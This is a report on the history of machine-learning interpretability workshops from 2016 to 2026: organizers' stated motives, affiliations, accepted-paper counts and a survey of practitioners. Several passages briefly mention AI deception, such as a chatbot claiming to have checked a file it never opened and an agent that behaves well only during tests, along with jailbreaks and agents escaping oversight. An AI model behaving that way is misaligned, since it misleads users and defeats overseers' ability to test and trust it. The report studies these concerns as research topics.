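In 2009, Craig Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it what the people were feeling. A standard analysis showed activity in the salmon's brain. The team had tested 8,064 small blocks of tissue separately and counted any result that would occur by chance less than once in a thousand times. With that many tests, about eight blocks should pass by chance, and 16 passed. After the team corrected for the number of tests, none remained.

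Maxime Méloux, Giada Dirupo and colleagues took this as their starting point in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), which appeared later in the same month as the San Diego workshop. They argue that feature attribution, probing, sparse autoencoders and even methods that intervene on a network can all yield plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing.

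The autoencoder that O'Brien and colleagues trained on Phi-3 Mini has 24,576 entries. An analyst who tested each one for a link to some behavior, at a significance threshold of 0.001, should expect about 25 to pass by chance even if none had a real link. O'Brien's team largely avoided this problem by testing its candidates with interventions, which would rarely confirm an entry that had passed by chance.

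Besides correcting for the number of tests, Méloux and colleagues propose treating an explanation as an estimate, like the average height of a population calculated from a sample. Researchers would report its uncertainty and test it against a specific alternative.

Suppose an analyst trains a probe on the hospital network's activations, and it detects a recent stay 85 percent of the time. To test whether the network learned the concept, she makes twenty copies of it with random weights and trains a probe on each. If six of those probes reach 85 percent or more, the original result is no evidence of learning. This is quite possible, because a recent stay is an entry in the record and even a network with random weights passes much of its input along.

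Some questions may have no single right answer, a problem statisticians call a lack of identifiability. One example is the choice between the two formulas for the hospital network in the last section. In an earlier paper, Méloux, Peyrard and others trained tiny networks on simple logical rules and found that several different circuits could each reproduce a network's behavior, and that one circuit could fit several interpretations of what it computed. If this also happens in large models, two teams could publish different circuits for the same behavior, and both circuits could pass the usual tests. An intervention can distinguish between two explanations only if they predict different results.

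The criticism is strong because it repeats a finding that the field has had since 2018 and has often ignored. But a network with random weights is a weak baseline. As with the sanity checks, a method can pass this comparison and still be wrong about what the trained network does. The choice of baseline matters more than the statistics, and it requires knowledge of the particular model.

Both sides of the dispute need these controls, though perhaps not equally. If a probe catches harmful requests it has never seen, its success is unlikely to be luck, even if the explanation for why it works is wrong. A claim to have found the mechanism has no such outside check, so the ambitious program depends more on sound statistics.

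### Seoul, July 2026

The third mechanistic interpretability workshop took up this dispute. Andrew Lee and Iván Arcuschin submitted the proposal to ICML, and its abstract describes a program designed to foster debate between pragmatic and ambitious approaches and to present new methods. The debate was a good subject for an application, because it is harder for a workshop's third edition to win a place at ICML.

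The workshop's site, Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop (2026), listed the venue as the COEX convention center in Seoul and the date as 10 or 11 July. The submission deadline was 8 May. No submission count, prize list or attendance figure for Seoul had turned up by early October 2026, so it is unclear whether the workshop grew beyond San Diego's 600 or which side its reviewers preferred.

Besides the interest of a debate, the organizers had another reason to hold one. Nanda was on the committee and had led the change at Google DeepMind, so a program without the other side might have looked like an endorsement of that change. The 2017 debate in Long Beach was between people who wanted interpretability and people who thought that testing could replace it. In Seoul, everyone in the dispute wanted to look inside models, but they disagreed about LeCun's question of when a measured result is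 enough and when one needs to know why.

### The December workshops

NeurIPS has scheduled several workshops on the subject for 11 to 13 December 2026, and none of them is called mechanistic.

The workshop "Interpretability as a Science: Toward Rigorous Foundations for Understanding LLMs" is scheduled for Friday, 11 December, in Sydney. Its page, NeurIPS's *Interpretability as a Science* (2026), lists seven organizers and about fifty accepted papers with their authors. Some of the organizers, including Gemma Moran and Patrik Reizinger, are known for work on identifiability, the issue that Méloux and colleagues consider critical. Many of the authors have done earlier mechanistic work. Yonatan Belinkov is an author on four of the papers, and Stefan Heimersheim, who helped organize the San Diego workshop, is an author on three.

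"Interpretability for Discovery: Understanding and Discovering Novel Knowledge in AI Models" meets the next day at the Atlanta site. Its premise is that a network trained on scientific data may have learned a pattern that no scientist knows, and that studying the network could reveal it. According to NeurIPS's *Interpretability for Discovery* (2026), Belinkov is also an organizer of this workshop, but its list of authors hardly overlaps with that of the Sydney workshop. The list includes scientists such as Markus Klute, a particle physicist, and Florian Engert, who studies the brains of young fish.

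The asthma pattern in the pneumonia records is a warning for this kind of work, because the pattern was really in the records but was not a true discovery about asthma. Physicists and biologists can often run an experiment to check whether a surprising pattern holds beyond the data, as the engineers who made solar cells could. Where experiments are impossible, as in much of astronomy, researchers have to rely on other observations.

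XAI4Science, on the Sydney list, has a similar purpose and an older name. It met at ICLR in April 2025 and at AAAI in January 2026. The January edition's organizers distinguish "blue" explainable AI, which communicates a model's output to its users, from "red", which probes a model, takes it apart and allows people to rebuild it (XAI4Science). They think scientific discovery needs the red kind. Most of WHI's program was blue. Mechanistic interpretability would count as red, although the topics listed for January also include attribution and self-explaining models.

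"Interpreting Agent Behavior", also in Sydney, is furthest from the study of weights. Its organizers observe that commercial agents such as Claude and Codex now run for hours or days, and that benchmarks record whether they succeed but not what they did (NeurIPS's *Interpreting Agent Behavior (IAB)*). They want to study agents' logs, how people instruct and correct agents, and how the two work together. If a hospital's agent rescheduled two hundred appointments overnight, the manager would need to know that it had canceled six it could not move, and at which step she should have intervened. She could learn this without examining the agent's activations, but she might need them to check whether its notes give the real reason for the cancellations.

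### Why no workshop is called mechanistic

The simplest explanation is that the group had already held its 2026 workshop in Seoul in July, and a December edition would have meant organizing a second one five months later. Its earlier workshops were in July 2024 and December 2025, so it has never held two in the same calendar year.

Selection could also explain the absence of a mechanistic workshop. NeurIPS rejected nearly four in five valid proposals, and one for a mechanistic workshop may have been among them. With a rejection rate that high, even a confirmed rejection would reveal little about how the reviewers saw the field. The chairs evidently did not object to the subject, given how many of its researchers will be in Sydney.

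A change of aim is harder to establish from a list of titles, but there is some evidence of one. Google DeepMind's team says in its post that its new work is broader than "mech interp" and that the name doesn't matter. If the best-known advocates of a label stop caring about it, others have less reason to use it in a proposal. A selection committee can also see what the work is for when a title mentions science, discovery or understanding agents, which it can't from the word "mechanistic".

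Yet the same group had used the old name in Seoul five months before, for a program on whether the old goal was still right. I think the calendar mostly explains the new name, and the change of aim explains only a little. If neither conference has a mechanistic interpretability workshop in 2027, that will be much better evidence that researchers have dropped the term.

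## Who organized the workshops and what reasons they gave, 2016–2026

None of the workshops planned for December 2026 has "mechanistic" in its title, but their organizers still had to tell other researchers why anyone should interpret a model, as the founders of WHI had done ten years earlier. The reasons organizers have given over the decade fall into five kinds:

- *Trust and accountability*: people who use a model, answer for it or live with its decisions should be able to check it. Auditing, law and fairness belong here.
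- *Application safety*: interpretability should prevent harm in settings such as medicine and transport.
- *Debugging*: developers should be able to find and correct a model's faults.
- *Scientific understanding*: researchers want to know how models work, or what models can teach them about the world.
- *Advanced-AI risk*: interpretability should help people detect and control dangerous, highly capable systems.

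The table below sorts ten workshops by these reasons. The coding is this report's own, and another reader could fairly change several entries. It is based only on what the organizers wrote in a conference program, a call for papers or their own website, not on the talks or papers. A reason counts if the organizers argued that interpretability is needed for it. If they only included it in a list of subjects, the entry is marked "topic". For example, the organizers of the last WHI listed "Transparent models for auditability" among thirteen subjects in their call (ICML, 2020), but did not argue that auditors need such models. The table distinguishes the two kinds of safety by the harm that the organizers describe. Where they describe none, the entry reads "safety, kind unclear".

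| Workshop | Organizers' affiliations | Reasons, in the organizers' words |
|---|---|---|
| WHI, ICML 2016 | IBM (2), Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence (1) | none of the five: "a very exciting time to study interpretable machine learning" |
| WHI, ICML 2017 | IBM (2), Cambridge (1), not listed (1) | trust: "adopted, trusted"; application safety: "safely used by decision makers in mission-critical applications"; debugging (topic): "diagnosing and debugging" |
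| *Interpretable Machine Learning*, NIPS 2017 | Microsoft (2), not listed (3) | science: "new insights into the processes driving crime events"; application safety: "rare but costly mistakes"; accountability (topic): "AI ethics"; safety, kind unclear (topic): "safe AI" |
| WHI, ICML 2020 | IBM (3), Cambridge (2), Google Brain (1), Partnership on AI (1) | accountability (topic): "auditability"; debugging (topic): "diagnosing, and debugging" |
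| XAI in Action, NeurIPS 2023 | Bosch (5), Harvard (2), UC San Diego (2), eBay (1) | accountability (topic): "model auditing"; debugging (topic): "model debugging"; science (topic): "Natural Sciences" |
| Mechanistic workshop, ICML 2024 | universities (5), Google DeepMind (1), Pr(Ai)²R Group (1) | application safety: "high-stakes situations"; debugging: "undesirable behavior"; science: "a deeper understanding of how machine learning systems work" |
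| Workshop on Actionable Interpretability, ICML 2025 | Technion (1), Tel Aviv (1), not listed (5) | debugging: "actionable improvements in model design, training, and deployment"; application safety (topic): "high-stakes, less-explored domains"; accountability (topic): "biases" |
| Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop, NeurIPS 2025 | universities (6), safety organizations (3), Google DeepMind (1), Guide Labs (1), Pr(Ai)²R Group (1), not listed (1) | science: "a fundamental scientific challenge"; advanced-AI risk: "sophisticated adversarial or deceptive behavior" |
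| Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop, ICML 2026 | universities (4), Google DeepMind (1), Poseidon Research (1) | science and advanced-AI risk: same words as in 2025; safety, kind unclear: "significant issues for safety" |
| Interpreting Agent Behavior, NeurIPS 2026 | not listed | debugging: "debug failures"; trust and accountability: "governance, and calibrated trust"; safety, kind unclear: "safety, cost, and reliability risks" |

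Some affiliations come from neighboring years. The 2017 program lists no affiliations for WHI organizers, so the table uses those ICML printed a year earlier for Kush Varshney, Dmitry Malioutov and Adrian Weller. Been Kim moved from the Allen Institute to Google Brain sometime between 2016 and 2020. Tal Haklay's Technion affiliation comes from the 2026 edition of the actionability workshop. People with two affiliations count once. Martin Wattenberg, of Harvard and Google DeepMind, counts under universities, and Zico Kolter, of Carnegie Mellon and Bosch, counts under Bosch.

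Trust or accountability appears in six of the ten rows, and so does debugging. Scientific understanding appears in five, application safety in four and advanced-AI risk in two.

### What the organizers argued

The founders of WHI gave no reason for it in their short entry in the 2016 program. The next year, ICML printed the same opening with two more paragraphs, in which the organizers described doctors choosing treatments, judges choosing prison sentences and business executives choosing which companies to buy. They wrote that black boxes offer "little comfort to decision makers". Only the first two of these decisions can put anyone's life or liberty at risk, but all three people have to answer for a decision they made with a model's help. The main argument was therefore about trust, and the organizers mentioned safety only in the word "safely".

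Another workshop in Sydney that day, on autonomous vehicles, put safety first. Its organizers asked in the same program, "How to achieve near-zero fatality?", and listed safety and explainability among the special requirements of a self-driving car's vision. They expected at least 200 participants. Someone in 2017 whose main concern was preventing deaths caused by machine learning might well have gone there instead of to WHI.

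In their 2020 call, the WHI organizers no longer mentioned doctors and judges. They wanted tools for "specific stakeholders", such as lawyers, policymakers and medical professionals, but did not mention harm. ICML gave a different reason in the conference program, that interpretability is a bridge to other AI research, such as reasoning and planning. The organizers of XAI in Action didn't mention safety in their call either, although they invited Leilani Gilpin to speak on "Explaining Self-Driving Cars for Accountable Autonomy". The coding would miss safety in a workshop where only the speakers discussed it.

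The organizers of the Workshop on Actionable Interpretability started from the complaint that their field's insights "have rarely influenced real-world AI development". They wanted better models but left open which faults to fix first. The page for the next edition, which takes place in San Francisco two days from now, calls for concrete improvements in "model alignment, robustness, and real-world applications" (COLM, 2026). Alignment was not among the topics of the 2025 call. The word is common in work on advanced-AI risk, but companies also use it for making a chatbot polite, so the entry for this reason would be "safety, kind unclear".

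### Borderline cases

The organizers of the 2017 symposium named "safe AI" as one of nine fields that stood to gain from interpreting models, alongside causality and social science. In the call for papers, they put "Safe AI and AI Ethics" on one line. They didn't specify the danger in either list. The only harm they described was an accident in a self-driving car, an application safety problem for which they said straightforward black-box models "will not suffice". Researchers worried about highly capable systems also used the phrase "safe AI" in 2017, so the organizers may have meant it to include them, or they may have chosen a phrase broad enough for everyone.

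The 2024 mechanistic call is harder to classify. Its organizers began with "ever larger and more capable" models, which sounds like advanced-AI risk, but went on to say that people were deploying these models in real-world settings and would find it hard to rely on them "in high-stakes situations". Such situations include both using a model in a hospital and letting an agent run a company's software. The table lists the call under application safety because the organizers described the problem of relying on deployed models and did not mention models that hide their aims.

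The same call also mentions jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into breaking its rules. They fit neither kind of safety well. When somebody tricks a chatbot into explaining how to make a firebomb, the danger comes from the person, and the model is neither deceiving anyone nor pursuing an aim of its own. The organizers asked whether researchers could "validate that our understanding is correct by doing something useful", and gave preventing jailbreaks and flattery as examples. Preventing jailbreaks has a real safety benefit, but in this passage its purpose is to test whether researchers understand the model.

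The organizers of the NeurIPS 2025 workshop wrote that, without a better understanding of networks, people are less able to predict what a model will do, ensure it is reliable, or "detect sophisticated adversarial or deceptive behavior." The table leaves out reliability because an unreliable model may be dangerous or merely annoying. "Adversarial" is also ambiguous, since researchers use it both for inputs that an attacker has altered to fool a model and for a model that works against its users. "Deceptive" is more definite. A weak model can deceive, as when a chatbot claims to have checked a file it never opened, but "sophisticated" suggests something more like an agent that behaves well only during tests. This short phrase is the clearest reference to advanced-AI risk in any of the ten workshops' texts.

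"Interpreting Agent Behavior" has nearly the same subject. Its organizers want to build what is missing between records of agents' actions and "meaningful human oversight". The definition of advanced-AI risk includes agents that escape oversight, but the uses the organizers describe are ordinary, such as an engineer comparing designs or a customer watching what an agent spends. They also advertised the workshop to language researchers through ACL's *The First Workshop on Interpreting Agent Behavior* (2026), using the same sentences about agents that run for hours or days.

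The number of workshops that cite advanced-AI risk depends on these decisions. On the loosest reading, which counts every unclear mention of safety and the 2024 call, five of the ten do: all three mechanistic workshops, the 2017 symposium and "Interpreting Agent Behavior". On the strictest, which takes "deceptive" to refer only to trickery by attackers, none do. On both readings, WHI scores zero and the mechanistic workshops score at least as high as any others.

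### The people in both phases

The five workshops in the table from before 2024 had 23 organizers between them, and the three mechanistic workshops had 17. Nobody organized workshops in both groups, but the two phases are connected through speakers and co-authors.

Been Kim is the best-known link between the earlier workshops and the mechanistic ones. She organized all three editions of WHI in the table and, with Andrew Wilson and William Herlands, the 2016 Barcelona workshop. Readers didn't always take from these meetings what the organizers had emphasized. The Barcelona organizers gave the example of learning what drives crime. In *#NIPS2016* (2016), a post on the blog Nuit Blanche that thanked Wilson and Kim, the blogger instead saw a "societal issue" and asked whether people can tell when a model is biased or about to fail. Kim gave a keynote at the second mechanistic workshop in 2025.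 By then she was a senior staff research scientist at Google DeepMind, where Neel Nanda also worked.

According to ICML's *Panel Discussion* (2017), Bernhard Schölkopf sat on WHI's closing panel in Sydney with Kim, Varshney and Tony Jebara, and Weller moderated. Jebara also gave a talk in Sydney on interpretability through causality, which is Schölkopf's subject. Four months later Schölkopf was an invited speaker at the Long Beach symposium.

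Julius Adebayo has the fullest record of participation in both phases. He led the 2018 work on sanity checks, with Kim as a co-author, and spoke at the debugging workshop in 2021. At XAI in Action, when he was a postdoctoral fellow at Prescient Design, he was on the panel and gave a talk, "Confronting the Faithfulness Challenge with Post-hoc Model Explanations". Two years later, as the founder of Guide Labs, he was on the committee of the second mechanistic workshop.

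Wattenberg was also on that committee. He appears to have been an invited speaker at WHI in 2018, which would make him the second member who had taken part in the earlier workshops. He had also worked on the Othello network with Nanda and Andrew Lee, who were also organizers in 2025, and may have joined through them.

Chris Olah was on the mechanistic side from the start. On the day of the first WHI, he spoke at a different workshop about looking inside networks, and he later gave talks at the mechanistic workshops of 2024 and 2025.

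Adebayo and Kim probably strengthened the field's older doubts within the mechanistic community rather than introducing them. The first committee, which included neither of them, had already asked about illusions and negative results. Their influence may be reflected in the second workshop's rule against hiding limitations and in the request in its Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop newsletter that authors publish their code and data.

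The committees of the later workshops overlap. Mor Geva helped organize both the first mechanistic workshop and the Workshop on Actionable Interpretability. Fazl Barez helped organize the first two mechanistic workshops and co-wrote the position paper on actionability. Orgad and colleagues acknowledge that the paper draws in part on discussions at the actionability workshop. Nanda is the only person on all three mechanistic committees.

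### Is the mechanistic phase driven by safety?

Saphra and Wiegreffe wrote that many mechanistic interpretability researchers belonged to a community worried about catastrophe from advanced AI. The organizers' stated reasons only partly support the conclusion that this worry led to the workshops.

On the 2025 site, the organizers mention deception briefly between two sentences about science. In the first, they call understanding networks a fundamental scientific challenge, and in the second, they warn that many of the field's "deepest scientific mysteries" may stay out of reach. In July, the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop (2025) sent out Nanda's invitation to submit any work that would "advance our ability to use the internal states of neural networks to understand them". He named no further purpose. The 2026 organizers wrote in their proposal to ICML that ignorance of how networks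 work causes problems "for safety and scientific understanding". In their April Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop newsletter to prospective authors, they asked for methods, tools, applications, evaluations and theory, but mentioned neither safety nor scientific understanding.

One explanation is that the organizers played down their fears to get past selection committees. The announcement of the first workshop offers a partial check, because it appeared on the Alignment Forum, where nobody needed to play them down. *Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop Happening at ICML 2024* opens with the field's growing "legitimacy as an academic field" and a chance for "field building and sharing recent progress". Nanda welcomed anything that brought researchers closer to "a principled understanding of model internals", even work outside the mechanistic tradition. The announcement is weak evidence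 that the organizers gave academics and their own community the same reasons. People on the forum already thought that understanding models would make advanced AI safer, so Nanda had no need to repeat it to them.

The emphasis on science also reveals little about motive. An organizer worried about deceptive AI and one curious about how networks add numbers would both write that understanding networks is a scientific challenge, the first because she thinks understanding is the way to catch deception. A mention of deception reveals somewhat more, because only the first organizer has much reason to bring it up, unless both think it will make the proposal sound urgent.

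Three of the thirteen organizers of the 2025 mechanistic interpretability workshop worked for organizations concerned with AI safety: Stefan Heimersheim at FAR.AI, a nonprofit that does safety research; Lawrence Chan at METR, which tests what AI agents can do on their own; and Matthew Wearden at MATS, a mentoring program whose London office he ran. Atticus Geiger's Pr(Ai)²R Group could also count as one, since its name stands for practical AI alignment and interpretability research. No one on the committees of WHI or XAI in Action worked for such an organization. The Partnership on AI, where Alice Xiang worked in 2020, came closest, but it was more concerned with accountability.

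By the same measure, the 2024 committee had nobody from a safety organization, except perhaps Geiger, and the 2026 committee has nobody who is plainly from one. But these affiliations make the involvement of safety people look more confined to 2025 than it was. Chan was on the 2024 committee as a doctoral student at Berkeley, and Barez went from a fellowship listed under Oxford University in 2024 to one at Oxford's AI governance initiative in 2025. Max Tegmark, listed in 2024 as a professor at MIT, is also a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI. The 2026 committee of six was also the first under the new limit of eight organizers, which left less room for anyone. It kept the sentence about deception. The organizers may simply have copied it from the previous year's website, but they could have cut it if they had disagreed with it.

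I think concern about advanced AI explains why several of these people took up the field and why the workshops found volunteers, but it explains much less of what they asked others to submit. The thirteen committee members came from different research backgrounds and had to write a call for papers they could all accept. Adebayo is known for showing that explanations mislead people, and Geiger for work on the theory of causes in networks. Either could have wanted the workshop for reasons that have little to do with deceptive AI.

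If the organizers' backgrounds are considered for the mechanistic workshops, they should be considered for WHI too. Weller, who became a WHI organizer in 2017, also helped run "Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild" in 2016 and 2017. The two organizers from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute worked with him on the 2016 edition, and Jacob Steinhardt worked with him on both. Steinhardt later co-wrote the paper on the "Mary" and "John" circuit. So at least one WHI organizer had worked closely with people who feared advanced AI, though none of the WHI texts in the table suggests this.

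The organizers' employers may also have had motives. Two of WHI's three organizers in 2016 and three of its seven in 2020 worked at IBM, which sells software to banks, hospitals and governments, whose staff have to justify their decisions. That fits a call about doctors, judges and executives. Google DeepMind builds the kind of model that Nanda's team studies and has reasons to want to know what those models are doing. No organizer mentioned these interests, though they are compatible with everything the organizers wrote.

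## What the accepted papers studied, 2016–2026

Accepted papers are better evidence of what researchers were doing than calls for papers, which record what organizers hoped to receive. Four lists of titles allow a comparison across the decade. WHI accepted 24 papers in 2016 and nine in 2017, according to its *Proceedings of the 2016 ICML Workshop on Human Interpretability in Machine Learning* and *Proceedings of the 2017 ICML Workshop on Human Interpretability in Machine Learning*. The 2017 symposium's proceedings, *Interpretable Machine Learning*, list 25. The Workshop on Actionable Interpretability accepted 82 in 2025.

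There is a large gap between these lists. The first mechanistic workshop accepted 93 papers in 2024, but its page at ICML gives only the titles of the five prize winners, which are not a fair sample. For December 2026, NeurIPS has so far published the papers' authors but not their titles. This section therefore relies on one workshop for the recent period. Its organizers asked for uses of interpretability, so it probably attracted more papers on changing models than a general workshop would have.

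### Counting by title

The count below was made for this report from the papers' titles alone. It includes each paper once by the kind of model it studies and once by its method.

- *Rules, trees and additive models* include weighted sums, short formulas and ensembles, which combine many decision trees and are hard to read.
- *Image networks* include image generators and CLIP, which matches pictures with captions.
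- *Language models* count only if the words "language model" or "LLM" appear in the title. Three of these models also take images.
- *Other black-box predictors* are neural networks with no stated subject and classifiers that someone explains from outside.

The method category "theory or evaluation" covers definitions, legal arguments, datasets, and tests of existing methods. A paper whose title mentions both looking inside a model and changing it counts as intervention. The 2017 paper "Attentive Explanations" counts under image networks because its only subject label in the proceedings is computer vision.

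| Model studied | WHI 2016 | WHI 2017 | Symposium 2017 | All three | Actionable 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules, trees and additive models | 6 | 2 | 4 | 12 (21%) | 0 |
| Image networks | 1 | 0 | 5 | 6 (10%) | 9 (11%) |
| Other black-box predictors | 6 | 1 | 7 | 14 (24%) | 13 (16%) |
| Language models | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 29 (35%) |
| Not placed | 11 | 6 | 9 | 26 (45%) | 31 (38%) |
| Total | 24 | 9 | 25 | 58 | 82 |

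| Method | WHI 2016 | WHI 2017 | Symposium 2017 | All three | Actionable 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretable by design | 8 | 1 | 6 | 15 (26%) | 8 (10%) |
| Post-hoc explanation | 7 | 2 | 7 | 16 (28%) | 9 (11%) |
| User study | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 (1%) |
| Analysis of internals | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 (5%) | 23 (28%) |
| Intervention | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 15 (18%) |
| Theory or evaluation | 4 | 3 | 4 | 11 (19%) | 12 (15%) |
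| Not placed | 5 | 3 | 5 | 13 (22%) | 14 (17%) |
| Total | 24 | 9 | 25 | 58 | 82 |

The clearest change is in method. The share of papers that examine or alter the inside of a model rose from 5 percent (3 of 58) to 46 percent (38 of 82). The 13 unplaced early papers can't explain the whole rise, since counting them all as studies of internals would bring the early share only to 28 percent.

Many of the papers not classified by model are essays about interpretability in general, such as Lipton's two. Others have titles that don't name a model. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark by Aaron Mueller, Atticus Geiger, Sarah Wiegreffe and twenty others, is unclassified although its introduction is about language models. Nine other unclassified papers from 2025 have titles with terms that plainly come from work on language models, such as "deception probes" and "emergent misalignment". Adding these ten would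 bring language models to 39 of 82 papers, or 48 percent, so the 35 percent in the table is a low estimate.

Four of the early titles concern text, so the subject was not new in 2025, but those papers studied text classifiers and topic models, which sort documents by theme.

No title from 2025 mentions a rule, a tree or an additive model, though two unplaced papers, on treatment effects and on missing values, may well use them. Researchers who design readable models had also held their own workshop in Vancouver seven months earlier. By 2025, work on interpretability by design more often concerned neural networks. They are the subject of five of the eight 2025 papers in the interpretability-by-design row, compared with two of the 15 early ones. One of the five is about image classifiers that must identify a set of named concepts before giving an answer.

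Titles are a poor guide to whether a paper included a user study. Ribeiro and colleagues' 2016 paper, for example, reported an experiment with paid workers that its title doesn't mention. The only entry in the user-study row is "Rethinking Crowdsourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations". A broader count could add a 2017 paper on the "promise and peril" of human evaluation and a 2016 paper that compared where people and networks look in a picture, though participants in the latter did not judge an explanation. The share would still be tiny in both periods.

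Medicine has remained a small and steady topic. Three of the early titles clearly concern medical data (a clock-drawing test, breast scans and insurance claims), as do four from 2025.

### Two typical papers

Eleven of the 58 early papers explained an image network or another black box after training, including *Model-Agnostic Interpretability of Machine Learning*, the WHI paper on LIME. In 2025, 18 of the 29 papers on language models examined or altered the models' internals. One of the 18 is a poster in which O'Brien and colleagues made Phi-3 Mini refuse more requests.

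| | Ribeiro and colleagues, 2016 | O'Brien and colleagues, 2025 workshop |
|---|---|---|
| What needs explaining | one prediction | one kind of behavior, refusal |
| What counts as an explanation | a short weighted sum of inputs that imitates the model near this case | one entry in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary that mediates refusal |
| Evidence for it | the sum's outputs match the model's on altered copies of the case, and people use it to pick the better of two models | holding the entry at a high value makes the model refuse more |
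| Access required | the model's answers | the model's activations |
| Who has to understand it | the person relying on the prediction | the researcher changing the model |

For the hospital network, the first kind of explanation is LIME's two scores of 0.17. The second is the activation for "recently in hospital", and setting it to zero lowers the predicted risk.

The second kind of evidence is stronger on one point, because it shows that the activation affects the answer, although part of the refusal feature's effect may have been general disruption. Ribeiro and colleagues judged explanations partly by whether a person could use them, but in the later study, of Phi-3 Mini, only the researchers used the feature.

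Neither paper represents every paper on its list. In eight of the early papers, the model is itself a rule list, a formula or something similar, so it is its own explanation and nobody has to show that the explanation is faithful.

### A survey of conference papers

The organizers of XAI in Action were surprised by how few applied papers they received, and several of them later did a larger count. Their ICML paper, *Position* (Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, 2026), covers main-conference papers at NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, which had passed much stricter review than workshop papers.

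They took papers from six meetings between 2023 and 2025 and kept those with words such as "interpretable" or "explainability" in the abstract. They then used Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google language model, to pick out the 617 that were mainly about explaining machine-learning models. Gemini also answered 20 yes-or-no questions about what each paper claimed to have done, but none about the quality of the work.

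The average shares across the six meetings were:

| Claim | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| A new method is the main contribution | 77% |
| Experiments show a concrete downstream benefit | 76% |
| Experiments test faithfulness | 56% |
| A new measure for evaluating explanations | 17% |
| A formal definition of interpretability or explainability | 11% |
| A user study | 11% |

The second row fits poorly with Srinivas's claim, in his post about the paper, that "very few think about applications, evaluations or definitions." He is right about definitions. He is wrong about applications if a claimed benefit counts as one, and more than half of the papers did evaluate faithfulness. The gap arises partly because Gemini was to answer yes if, for example, a paper used an explanation to debug a model or to find a spurious correlation in an experiment, which a researcher can do in an afternoon on public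 data. Srinivas and his colleagues were looking for cases like the solar-cell study, in which a method changed what people did at work, and the survey has no question about that.

Moshkovitz and colleagues checked Gemini's accuracy by answering 25 randomly chosen questions by hand, and agreed with it on 22 (88 percent). With so few cases, the true rate of agreement could be anywhere from about 70 to 96 percent. Errors matter most for the small shares. If Gemini got a random 12 percent of the questions wrong, it would report user studies in 12 percent of papers even if there were none. Its errors are probably not random, since a user study is easier to recognize than a claim about theory, but the 11 percent figure for user studies is still rough.

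Gemini classed half of the papers as mainly about models that are interpretable by construction, which looks odd because it classed only 16 percent as mainly about models other than neural networks. Some papers in the first group built readable parts into neural networks, as several did at the 2025 workshop. Gemini may also have used "interpretable" loosely, which would be the problem Lipton raised in 2016.

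Moshkovitz and colleagues asked the same questions about papers from two specialized conferences in 2025, CVPR for computer vision and ACL for language processing. About a fifth of the papers at each claimed a user study, nearly twice the share at the general conferences. The published shares are consistent with samples of only 26 CVPR papers and 56 ACL papers, so the fifth at CVPR would be five papers.

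### What researchers reported using

The second part of their study was a questionnaire about a recent project. Of the 43 respondents, nine had used only inherently interpretable models, and Moshkovitz and colleagues based their main results on the other 34. Most worked in universities.

These 34 respondents used different methods from those most common at the conferences. Feature attribution was the main subject of 18 percent of the conference papers, but 71 percent of the respondents had used it, through 16 different techniques in all. Only four, or 12 percent, had used mechanistic interpretability. The questionnaire doesn't show whether the others hadn't yet caught up with newer methods or didn't need them, for example because they predict patients' risk from tables of records and have no language model to analyze.

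They also chose and checked their methods casually. More than half picked a method because it was easy to use or well documented, and 29 percent because rigorous research supported it. Fifteen of the 34 did not know how to check the quality of an explanation. Eight had not evaluated correctness, and five of those expected their explanations to be right because the explanations matched what they already believed. In Caruana's asthma case, an explanation that agreed with a doctor's expectations would have hidden the error.

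Even so, 44 percent said the methods had helped significantly and another 32 percent moderately. Moshkovitz and colleagues warn that people who found explanations useful may have been more likely to answer. They also point to the data scientists studied by Kaur and colleagues, who trusted tools they misread. Of the nine people who used only interpretable models, seven reported significant help and two moderate help. This could support Rudin's argument for such models, but nine people are too few to settle the question, and they may have had easier problems.

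### Foundations or methods

Moshkovitz and colleagues conclude that the field has worked in the wrong order, by inventing methods before agreeing on what an explanation is for. They would have authors answer five questions:

1. What exactly is the explanation supposed to achieve, and for whom?
2. Could an experiment prove the claim wrong?
3. Does a test show that the explanation is faithful?
4. Is there a real use for it?
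5. Has anyone evaluated it with people in that setting?

O'Brien and colleagues would do well on the first four criteria because they had a defined behavior, a test that could fail, a causal check and an obvious use. They fall short on the fifth because they did not evaluate the feature with the people who would operate or talk to the model. Ribeiro and colleagues come closer, although their workers were not experts doing their own jobs.

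Moshkovitz and colleagues address the objection that deep learning also advanced by trial and error, long before anyone had a theory of it. They answer that deep learning had a clear signal of progress, because predictions on shared benchmarks kept improving, whereas interpretability has no such signal. Their answer is persuasive for explanations meant to help people, but weaker for mechanistic work. *MIB* ranks methods for locating circuits and other causal parts of a language model by how faithfully they represent its behavior, with public leaderboards, and reports that the results increase confidence in "real progress in the field". A benchmark of this kind measures progress in faithfulness, though not in usefulness.

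The criticism also applies to less of the recent workshop than its title suggests, because Moshkovitz and colleagues exempt research on internals that mainly aims at scientific understanding. Some of the 23 papers on internals from 2025 would qualify for this exemption, although the workshop was about practical use.

### Language models or interpretability?

Machine learning as a whole turned to language models between 2017 and 2025, so interpretability researchers would have studied them more even if their ideas had stayed the same. The rise from no titles to at least 29 is therefore weak evidence of a change in interpretability itself. The cause of the change in method is harder to identify, and comparing papers on similar models is one way to investigate it.

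| Papers | Internals or intervention | By design or post-hoc | Other or not placed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016–17, image networks and other black boxes | 3 | 13 | 4 | 20 |
| 2025, image networks and other black boxes | 7 | 11 | 4 | 22 |
| 2025, language models | 18 | 0 | 11 | 29 |

Among papers on models other than language models, the share that examined the model's internals rose from 15 to 32 percent, a difference of four papers that could easily be chance. Among papers on language models, the share was 62 percent, and no title mentioned a post-hoc explanation or a model designed to be readable. Most of the visible change in method therefore came with language models.

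One plausible reason for the connection is that feature attribution suits a model that takes a fixed list of inputs and returns one number, like the hospital's. A language model writes whole paragraphs, so it is less clear what a score for each input word would measure. Steering suits language models better because a researcher can change an activation and read what the model then writes. Many of the people who moved into the workshops had also learned their methods on language models, so the influence of the community is hard to separate from that of the subject.

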